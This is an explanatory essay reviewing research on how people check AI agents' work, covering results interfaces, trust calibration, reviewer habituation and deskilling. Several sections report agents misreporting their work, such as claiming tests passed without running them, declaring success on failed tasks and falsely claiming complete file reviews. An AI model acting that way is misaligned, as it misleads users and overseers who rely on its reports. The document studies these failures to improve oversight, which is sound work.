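In the aquarium task, a flowchart might show the agent opening the aquarium's website, looking up day tickets and passes, and comparing the totals. It would look the same whether the agent found the child's price or guessed it, so sensible steps are weak evidence of a correct result. Suppose an agent gets questions like this right 60% of the time, and its steps look sensible in 95% of runs with right answers and 80% of runs with wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing sensible steps should raise a user's trust in the answer from 60% to only about 64%. Seeing the child's price on a page the agent opened would be much stronger evidence.

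A view of the process can still help users find a missing step. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether the reviewers it relied on had children, which the task required. Flowcharts are much less useful when the agent included the right step but did it badly.

Supporting evidence can mislead people in a similar way. Some participants accepted wrong answers because they could see a source for everything they thought to check. Another pointed out that citations lead users through the same sources the agent used, which makes it hard to notice a better one that it never opened. Showing what the agent looked for and didn't find would help. One participant preferred the list because it showed this, whereas the other designs made the results look more certain than they were.

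### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

The third study tested a new interface that combined the list with the trace. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Selecting a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

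| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

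The effect size g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for small samples. Three of the four intervals include zero, and the fourth barely excludes it. The new interface could therefore have made people much faster or slightly slower at finding errors, and it could have raised or lowered their accuracy.

The four-point gain in accuracy is only two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. The gain came entirely from right answers, of which participants rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

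The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, participants were 1.4 points less confident after accepting a wrong answer than after accepting a right one. That doubt could have helped them decide which answers to check again. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both. If larger studies find the same pattern, the interface would make users more confident without helping them tell good work from bad.

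The green ticks may be part of the reason. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based them on the trace, as a real system probably would. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface displayed a tick beside it. Users might have overlooked the false entry in a long log, but the tick made it one of the most visible things on the screen.

Nine of the 12 participants also tended to check parts where mistakes would be easy to spot, such as the arithmetic, and often missed an error elsewhere. In the aquarium task, a user who works through the multiplication may feel she has checked the answer when she still needs to check the guessed price.

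The study may also have underestimated how much the interface could help. Participants could use a browser, and many did the task again themselves, which would reduce the measured difference between the two interfaces. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

### What an agent's report leaves out

Many users never open the trace and rely on the agent's report instead. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the reports from thousands of real coding sessions with logs that the software around the agents recorded. On average, a report mentioned about 9% of the agent's actions.

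That figure overstates the problem because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, even if the claim summed up twenty edits. The median session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, so the report could cover no more than 7% of the actions. A report that listed all 59 would be as tedious to read as the log.

Users also can't infer much about the quality of an agent's work from how much of it the report covers. When developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the report had left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than when they didn't.

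Unsupported claims are a more serious problem. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed, but the log contained searches through the test files and no test runs. In another, it reported sending its changes to a shared server, although it had only checked their status. The claims might still have been true if, for example, someone had run the tests elsewhere, but the user had no evidence for them from that session.

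The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63. The sample came from claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so this isn't a general error rate. A language model judged the same claims much more leniently, but its agreement with the human check was too poor for the researchers to draw conclusions from its verdicts.

Reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it, with a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions. Some of this follows from how the researchers measured resemblance, because a report can't match the plan better than it matches the log if every planned step appears in the log in the right order. The result still suggests a risk for users who approve a plan first, since a report that reads like the plan may reassure them most when they should be looking for departures from it.

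### What a claim of success is worth

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reports on an agent that attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work such as editing spreadsheets and changing settings. The agent completed 290 tasks and failed 71. In 64 of the failures it claimed success at the end, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it.

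The agent claimed success in 92% of its successes and 90% of its failures, so the claim was almost no evidence that it had succeeded. A user who knew only that the agent completed 80.3% of tasks should have been 80.3% confident that it had completed a given task. Reading the agent's claim of success should have raised her confidence only to 80.7%.

Claims of success aren't always so uninformative. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that wrote code to control a robot handling objects. Three combinations of model and software each made 75 attempts, and they falsely claimed success in 15%, 34% and 27% of their failures. The table compares the warranted trust before and after a claim of success:

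| Agent | Share of tasks completed | Share completed when the agent claimed success |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop agent in Kumar and colleagues | 80% | 81% |
| Weaker desktop agent in the same study | 32% | 45% |
| Robot agent with the fewest false claims | 73% | 95% |
| Robot agent with the most false claims | 49% | 73% |
| Third robot agent | 45% | 73% |

The studies used different tasks, models and software, so they can't show why the robot agents' claims were more informative. They do show that designers need to measure how informative their own agent's claims are. An agent with a high success rate may seem to report honestly only because most of its claims of success are true.

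The desktop agent's reasoning text was more informative than its final claim. In one failed run, the agent wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then marked it as done. Kumar and colleagues found phrases that suggested trouble, such as "going in circles", in 83% of failures and 45% of successes. Runs without such phrases succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 69% of runs with them. Part of the difference arises because failed runs were longer, so they had more room for such phrases. A results page could still show that the agent had reported difficulty, as long as it didn't treat every change of approach as a failure.

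### Claims to have checked everything

An agent's claim about how thoroughly it worked can mislead users more than a claim of success, because it gives them a reason not to check. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested such claims by asking agents to review sets of files, for example in a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough for every model to read in full. The researchers then compared each agent's report with a record of which files it had opened.

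Across 12 models and 1,140 runs, agents failed to open every file in 68% of the runs:

| What happened | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| It missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13% |
| It missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 19% |
| It missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 36% |

At most 366 of the 775 claims of a complete review (47%) could have been true, because only 366 agents opened every file. A file counted as opened if the agent saw a single distinctive line from it, so some of those 366 reviews were far from thorough.

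Agents that falsely claimed to have done a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

Models differed in how they misled users. When Claude Fable 5 missed files, it falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 53 cases and stayed silent about the gap in one. Grok-4.6 made the same false claim in 8 of 82 cases but stayed silent about the gap in 54. Checking only for false statements would make Grok-4.6 look far more honest than it was.

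The tasks were all file reviews, and some of the models now have newer versions, so the percentages may not apply to other work. But similar problems turn up in coding reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 69% of the unfaithful claims it studied as overstating success. In one case, the agent tested a plugin's startup only with a stand-in for the real program, but reported that the plugin should "start normally".

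### Misreporting that users describe

Users have noticed the problem too. *Babysitting AI Agents* analysed 163,487 Reddit posts, mostly from communities interested in coding and language models, and found 6,623 descriptions of agents failing to do delegated work as expected. Misrepresentation accounted for 17.3% of these descriptions. Its most common form was an agent misreporting what it had done, which accounted for 10.3% of all the descriptions. One user discovered that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged.

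These percentages don't show how often agents misreport their work, since people can't post about false reports they didn't notice. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how often a type of failure appeared on Reddit and how many of those users had experienced it.

Each survey participant rated five of 23 types of failure. Participants tended to expect the more serious types to be harder to notice (rank correlation of −0.61). Misreported actions, for example, were rated both serious and hard to notice. These ratings reflect people's expectations rather than how often they actually catch failures.

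To deal with misrepresentation, participants tended to suggest checking the agent's work by hand. After an agent changed more than requested, one participant made a habit of reading the actual changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. This is sensible when an agent's reports are unreliable, but it takes time.

### Taking users to the evidence

Designers can make checking by hand easier by showing users the few pages that contain evidence for the agent's answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 web tasks and judged that only about a quarter of the agents' steps contained such evidence. The rest were mostly scrolling, loading pages, and failed attempts. Their tool uses a language model to find the pages that support an answer, then reopens them live with the agent's search terms and filters in place and the important parts highlighted.

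In one example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, and the agent searches in Highland Park by mistake. An ordinary link might open the site's home page, where the mistake isn't visible. The tool shows the results page with the wrong location highlighted, and the user can correct it there without starting again.

Fourteen people used the tool for four tasks and an ordinary list of links for another four. They could read the agent's steps in both cases. Half the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had to submit a correct answer for each task. When they succeeded, they took 130 seconds on average with the tool and 168 without it. They submitted a correct answer in 46 of 56 trials with the tool and 42 of 56 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

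Faster checks are still useful because they make more results worth checking. Suppose a user's time is worth €30 an hour and she catches 60% of errors. A 168-second check is worthwhile if the average loss from leaving the result unchecked is more than about €2.33. If the check takes 130 seconds, the threshold falls to about €1.81.

The tool can also leave out the page a user needs. It found 86% of the pages that the researchers had identified as evidence, so a user who looks only at its selection may miss evidence in the other 14%. The tool cannot select a relevant page that the agent never opened.

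### Finding the choices that matter

A long coding or research task may involve hundreds of choices, but the user would want to know about only a few. For instance, an agent might change how it scores unanswered questions in an experiment, which could reverse the conclusion even though the code still runs. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* introduces AgentMonBench, a test of whether language models can find such choices and the evidence for them. It also presents a method for grouping the evidence by what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded, and linking it to the original records.

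One part of AgentMonBench uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did. Each model gets only the part of the session before the objection and has to identify which of the agent's choices caused it. With the original records, the eight models found at least one key piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. Every model improved when the evidence was organised, but the range rose only to 37% to 61%.

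The researchers also added their method to Codex for five research tasks. In one task, a test of the connection to an online service had passed by reusing a saved response, without contacting the service. Codex didn't mention this on its own, but with the added review it told the user that the live connection remained untested. Users need to know this because the passed test would otherwise look like good evidence that the connection worked.

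The main tests scored models on finding the right choices and evidence. They involved no users, so they can't show whether people given this evidence would catch more errors. In the aquarium studies, participants sometimes saw the relevant evidence and still accepted a wrong answer, so showing people the evidence may not be enough.

Some designers may prefer to have a second model make the final decision, but Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that more detailed traces made some language-model overseers more inclined to reject correct work. This finding is about models, not people.

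### Telling users when the agent is unsure

An agent can also direct users' attention by saying when it is unsure. Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) argue in *Keeping Agents Honest* that cues such as "I'm not sure…" motivate people to check an answer. They found positive effects on user experience in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145, so asking users to check doesn't have to make the product seem defective.

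How people checked also mattered. Those who checked through the agent's explanation reported lower trust and reliance than those who checked the information sources, but found the process more seamless. Higher trust and fewer interruptions aren't good enough reasons to choose a method. Checking a source should raise trust when it confirms the answer and lower it when it doesn't, so an average trust rating can't show which method works better. Asisof and colleagues also emphasise that users need some expertise to check efficiently and avoid relying on wrong answers.

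Cues can also discourage people from checking elsewhere. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions and a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw a measure of the chatbot's uncertainty about the whole answer, each step in its reasoning, or each word.

| Where the uncertainty appeared | Main effects compared with no cue |
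|---|---|
| Whole answer | People were less confident in their own answers |
| Each reasoning step | People were less confident and did less outside checking |
| Each word | People agreed with the chatbot more often |

None of the cues reliably improved accuracy. People who saw uncertainty for each step used web searches and the provided links less, perhaps because they felt the answers had already been checked. Shading uncertain words may have made the unshaded ones look more trustworthy than they were. The three displays also differed in how uncertainty was estimated and presented, so level of detail may not explain all the differences in results. Participants judged a chatbot's answers, and the results might be different for an agent's actions.

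Even a fairly good cue leaves many errors unmarked. The booking agent gets 40% of multi-city itineraries wrong. Suppose it shows an uncertainty warning on half of those and on a fifth of the ones it gets right. About 63% of the itineraries with a warning would then contain an error, as would about 29% of those without one. The itineraries with warnings would be well worth checking, but a user who treated the lack of a warning as an all-clear would be badly overtrusting the agent.

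Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence can also be a poor guide to which results are wrong. A warning tied to something observable, such as "child's ticket price estimated", avoids part of this problem because it shows the user what to check and doesn't depend on the agent's confidence.

### Designing the results page

These studies suggest building the results page around the user's request instead of the agent's account of its work. For the Lisbon trip, it might look like this:

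| What the user asked for | What the booking shows | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable flights | Not checked | None |
| Hotel within walking distance | 25-minute walk (the agent assumed 30 minutes was acceptable) | Map |
| Refundable room | Free cancellation until 9 May | Hotel's booking page |
| No more than €900 in total | €871 | Airline and hotel receipts |

The unchecked item comes first because it most needs the user's attention. It has its own label because "not checked" is different from "checked and found to be non-refundable". The first column should use the user's own words. If the agent wrongly took €900 as the budget for the hotel alone, a list based on its interpretation would repeat the mistake.

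For coding work, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking an agent's claims about outcomes when the log contains no action that verified them. The claim "All tests pass" would then appear with the test results or with a note that the agent hadn't run any tests. For work that leaves no receipt or booking page, *Babysitting AI Agents* suggests screenshots or short video replays as evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's report.

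No experiment has tested this combination, and a tidy page could create false confidence, as the green ticks may have done. A company could test for this by giving one group the new page and another the ordinary summary, then planting two kinds of error. Some would contradict an item on the page, such as a non-refundable room listed as refundable, and others would involve something the page leaves out, such as a misspelled passenger name. If users of the new page caught more of the first kind but fewer of the second than the other group, the page would be drawing their attention to the items it lists and away from the rest of the booking.

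## How trust changes with experience and after failures

Users who check an agent's finished work, such as a booking, can catch its mistakes and learn how far to trust it next time. With enough experience, their trust should settle near the agent's real success rate, provided they find out when it is wrong. Often they don't, so long experience can make them more confident without making their trust better calibrated.

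### Why unnoticed errors keep trust high

Suppose the booking agent is 80% reliable and the user notices a quarter of its errors. After 100 bookings, her experience looks like this:

| What happened | Bookings | What she counts it as |
|---|---|---|
| The agent got it right | 80 | Success |
| The agent got it wrong and she noticed | 5 | Failure |
| The agent got it wrong and she didn't notice | 15 | Success |

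She remembers 95 successes and 5 failures, so an agent that is 80% reliable appears to be 95% reliable. If she never mistakes a correct booking for a wrong one, the general rule is:

apparent reliability = 1 − (catch rate × error rate)

Her reasoning is sound, but 15 of the 95 bookings she counts as successes actually failed. More experience makes her more confident in her estimate without correcting it. After 20 bookings and one noticed error, the 95% interval around her estimate runs from about 76% to 99%, which includes the true figure of 80%. After 1,000 bookings and 50 noticed errors, it runs from about 93% to 96%, which excludes it.

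The problem can also reinforce itself. If she checks less because the agent seems reliable, and so catches 10% of its errors instead of 25%, the agent will appear 98% reliable. If an update then cuts its true reliability to 70%, it will still appear 97% reliable, which is better than it looked at the start.

Comparisons between agents can go wrong in the same way. If a second agent is 90% reliable but its errors are obvious enough that the user notices 80% of them, it appears 92% reliable to her. She would then prefer the first agent, even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

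People discover some silent errors later. A user who knew what share of errors she catches could also correct her estimate of the total by dividing the number she noticed by that share (5 ÷ 0.25 = 20). But few people know what share they catch, and their confidence is a poor substitute for knowing it.

### Checking code after successes and failures

The clearest evidence on confidence comes from an experiment with 36 people who could program in Python, most at an intermediate level. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each participant six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, its code had a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, its code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

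Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their work had to pass the checks before they handed it over, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

One task was to add up the charges on gym members' accounts. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal the error, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

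Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high in these 43 tasks as in the tasks where they fixed the defect.

Few of them had simply skipped checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks with a silent defect |
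|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. The biggest drop-off was between checking something and checking something relevant. In 23 tasks, participants only made checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. They may have felt confident because they had made an effort.

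After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done, and then did three more. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but those checks led them to recognise the defect more often. Learning about their misses may have helped, as one participant said it did. Practice with the tasks could also explain the gain, because no comparison group went without the results. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

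A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. In interviews held before the experiment, one regular AI user described a similar reaction, saying that finding out the AI had cited an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it".

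The 9% comes from only six people, and its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 38% even if their decisions are treated as independent. The paper also gives an overall rate of 40% for these 35 tasks, which would mean 14 fixes instead of 13. If the extra fix were in the smaller group, that group's rate would double to 18%.

Another reason for caution is the size of the drop in detection, to 9%. If a failure made people alert and the effect then wore off, detection should have returned to about 39%, the share of silent defects that participants fixed when the defect came before the visible failure in a round. Either one correct result made people less careful than they had been at first, or chance exaggerated the drop. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the finding as suggestive.

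More skilled programmers fixed a larger share of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success. Someone who delegates to agents every day may have learned to get work out of them without learning to find their mistakes.

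The researchers learned more from asking participants how thoroughly they had checked than from asking how confident they were. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, 0.93 points more thorough (out of 5) in the task where they fixed the defect. These ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's answers across tasks, since people who generally gave high ratings didn't check more than others. A designer who wants a quick warning sign could therefore ask "How thoroughly did you check this?" and look for answers below the user's usual level.

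The catch rates themselves won't transfer to other work. They ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, and the agent's first attempt was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, far more often than most people would tolerate. Participants also had nothing at stake, and one admitted making less effort because of it.

### What experienced users do differently

A laboratory study of six tasks can't show how trust changes over months of use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

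More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users' trust has become better targeted, because they focus less on routine actions and more on problems.

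The same figures also fit growing complacency. Experienced users gave up checking in advance in twice as many sessions, yet they still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes this more sceptical view, pointing out that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They may also attempt harder tasks, in which more goes wrong. The invented figures below show how an interruption rate of 9% could mean either better or worse oversight:

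| Per 100 turns | New user | Experienced user who monitors better | Experienced user who has grown complacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a problem | 10 | 12 | 25 |
| Problems the user interrupts | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Share of problems interrupted | 50% | 75% | 36% |

Real interruptions are a mixture, which makes the rate even harder to interpret. In a sample of 500,000, about 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to go on alone. (A model sorted the reasons.)

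The difference may also reflect who the experienced users are as much as what experience does. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. They may have been keener on agents from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval is people finding the setting they wanted. Newer data won't settle this, because Anthropic has since made auto mode the default.

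To tell better monitoring from growing complacency, a researcher would need to know which errors users missed. She could follow the same people from their first session to their 750th, plant comparable errors, and record which ones they caught and how often they interrupted good work. If users were monitoring better, their catch rate would hold steady or rise, with few needless interruptions. If they were growing complacent, it would fall even as they interrupted more often. Without planted errors, she could check how often users later had to undo work they had let through.

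### Do users give agents too little autonomy?

Anthropic also argues that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If so, many users undertrust their agents.

Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. By comparison, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

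Anthropic acknowledges that these durations measure different things. METR's five hours is how long the task would take a person, whereas the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. An agent might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes. METR also tested the model with no human interaction and nothing at stake, while in ordinary use the agent stops to ask questions and users interrupt it.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for trust. A user who delegated 100 such tasks and noticed a quarter of the failures would accept 37 or 38 bad results, so she would be right to watch the model closely even though it can do the work. To show that people grant too little autonomy, a study would have to show that they are better off granting more, after counting the errors they miss. The figures from Anthropic's staff come closer to showing this, but a model judged which sessions succeeded, and it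 could have missed silent errors too.

The claim may still be true for many tasks. Models have improved a lot since Opus 4.5, and a developer who can test code and restore the old version risks little by letting an agent run. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to check, and that the shift towards less approval may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

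### Reviewing agents' code over seven months

Software projects keep public records of how people review an agent's work, so researchers can follow the same reviewers over time. An agent proposes a code change by opening a pull request, and a reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or leave comments. In *Waypoint*, Felder and colleagues cite a study of these records as evidence that human supervision can weaken with exposure.

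For that study, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. They put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest tenth with the latest:

| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
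| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

From the first half of their reviews to the second, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew. Pull requests didn't get smaller, so easier work probably doesn't explain the rise. Reviewers also weren't becoming more lenient in general, since approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 38% in January 2025 to 29% in June, while approval of agents' code rose. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). The researchers argue that if reviewers' trust had just become better calibrated, they would have approved more but inspected just as closely.

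That last argument is weaker than it looks, because people comment on code mainly when they find something to discuss. Better code would therefore lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers read every line. All the main agents received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure whether their code improved. Yu and colleagues found that approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which counts against a general improvement in agents as the explanation. But teams may also learn which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, in which case the code would improve as their experience grew.

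The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The records don't separate reading time from waiting time, but most of the total was probably waiting.

Workload is a problem. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. But when a pull request contained a lot of AI-generated code, 57% paid more attention to whether the changes were unnecessarily large or complex, and only 7% reviewed it much as they would any other. Fewer comments could therefore come from reviewers who have given up, or from reviewers who now look at the overall approach instead of individual lines.

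We don't know what happened to the code after approval. If later approvals led to more bugs per change than earlier ones, reviewers had become too trusting, but if they led to fewer, the rise in approval was at least partly justified.

### Does using agents erode the skill to oversee them?

Skill also matters for oversight outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which a model rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of novices' sessions. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

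These expertise ratings are partly circular, because one sign of expertise was correcting the agent rather than being corrected by it. Work that passes its tests can also contain an undetected error. Still, the pattern agrees with the Python experiment, in which knowledge of the work helped but familiarity with agents didn't.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the more people delegate to agents, the less able they become to judge the agents' work. They build on Bainbridge's point that operators lose skills they seldom use. To catch an agent's errors, a user needs to know the work, think critically and stay alert to anything unusual. People maintain these abilities by doing the work that they now hand over to the agent.

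The paper also describes one way the damage could spread. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of good work when they train or evaluate agents. Tired users approve whatever is easy to approve, so training could favour confident summaries and plans that are pleasant to skim, which would make careful oversight even harder. This is a prediction, and the paper doesn't show it happening in any product.

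Several experiments support the first part of the argument, that people learn or remember less when AI does the work:

- In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had AI help.
- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. They chose whether to ask, so the weaker solvers may simply have asked more often.
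- Professional software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz about it, according to a trial by Shen and Tamkin that Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews.

The best-known evidence on whether people lose existing skills after they start using AI comes from medicine. In Poland, 19 experienced doctors began using AI to help them spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this an early signal, because a change in the patients or the season could also explain the difference.

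The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that skill loss depends on how people use AI and doesn't always happen. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The less experienced doctors didn't get significantly worse either.

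With so few doctors, the Norwegian study could have missed a modest loss of skill. The interval for the experienced group is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. But the study was planned in advance to answer this question, and its results don't suggest that skill loss is inevitable.

Fan's review describes a trial with 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without AI. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) uses the records of 10,419 people on a competitive programming site to draw a similar distinction between using AI in place of practice and using it alongside practice. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether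 AI is eroding skills across the population.

Mitchell and colleagues address the related objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the person has to follow and authorise. The Norwegian evidence also applies less well to agents for this reason. The doctors still examined every patient themselves while the AI pointed things out, but someone who delegates a whole task gets no such practice.

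The evidence suggests that people who let AI do their thinking tend to learn less about the task, which makes errors harder to find. None of these studies measured whether supervising agents for months makes people worse at catching errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who often delegated to AI were no worse at finding defects than those who rarely did, though 36 people are too few to rule out a real difference.

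### Giving users better evidence about reliability

If trust stays too high because users miss errors, the remedy is to reveal more of them. One method that takes little effort is to recheck a few results that the user has already accepted. In the opening example, 15 of the 95 bookings she took for successes were wrong. If she picked ten of the 95 at random and checked them thoroughly, she would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one error, and she could learn more about the agent than by glancing at a hundred bookings.

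A company can audit a random sample of finished work and publish the success rate for each kind of task. It should restart the count whenever it changes the model.

Planting errors in an agent's work can show users how many they miss. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers treat a missed planted error as a warning sign and respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. The system should tell users afterwards which errors were planted. Otherwise they will count those errors against the agent and underestimate its reliability.

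They also propose that people regularly do some of the work without AI and write down their own answers to important questions before seeing the agent's. Both take time, and people may dislike systems that make them think harder. Tracking how long employees spend on each review could reveal declining attention, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that it is also workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. A reviewer who knows she is being timed can leave the page open while she does something else.
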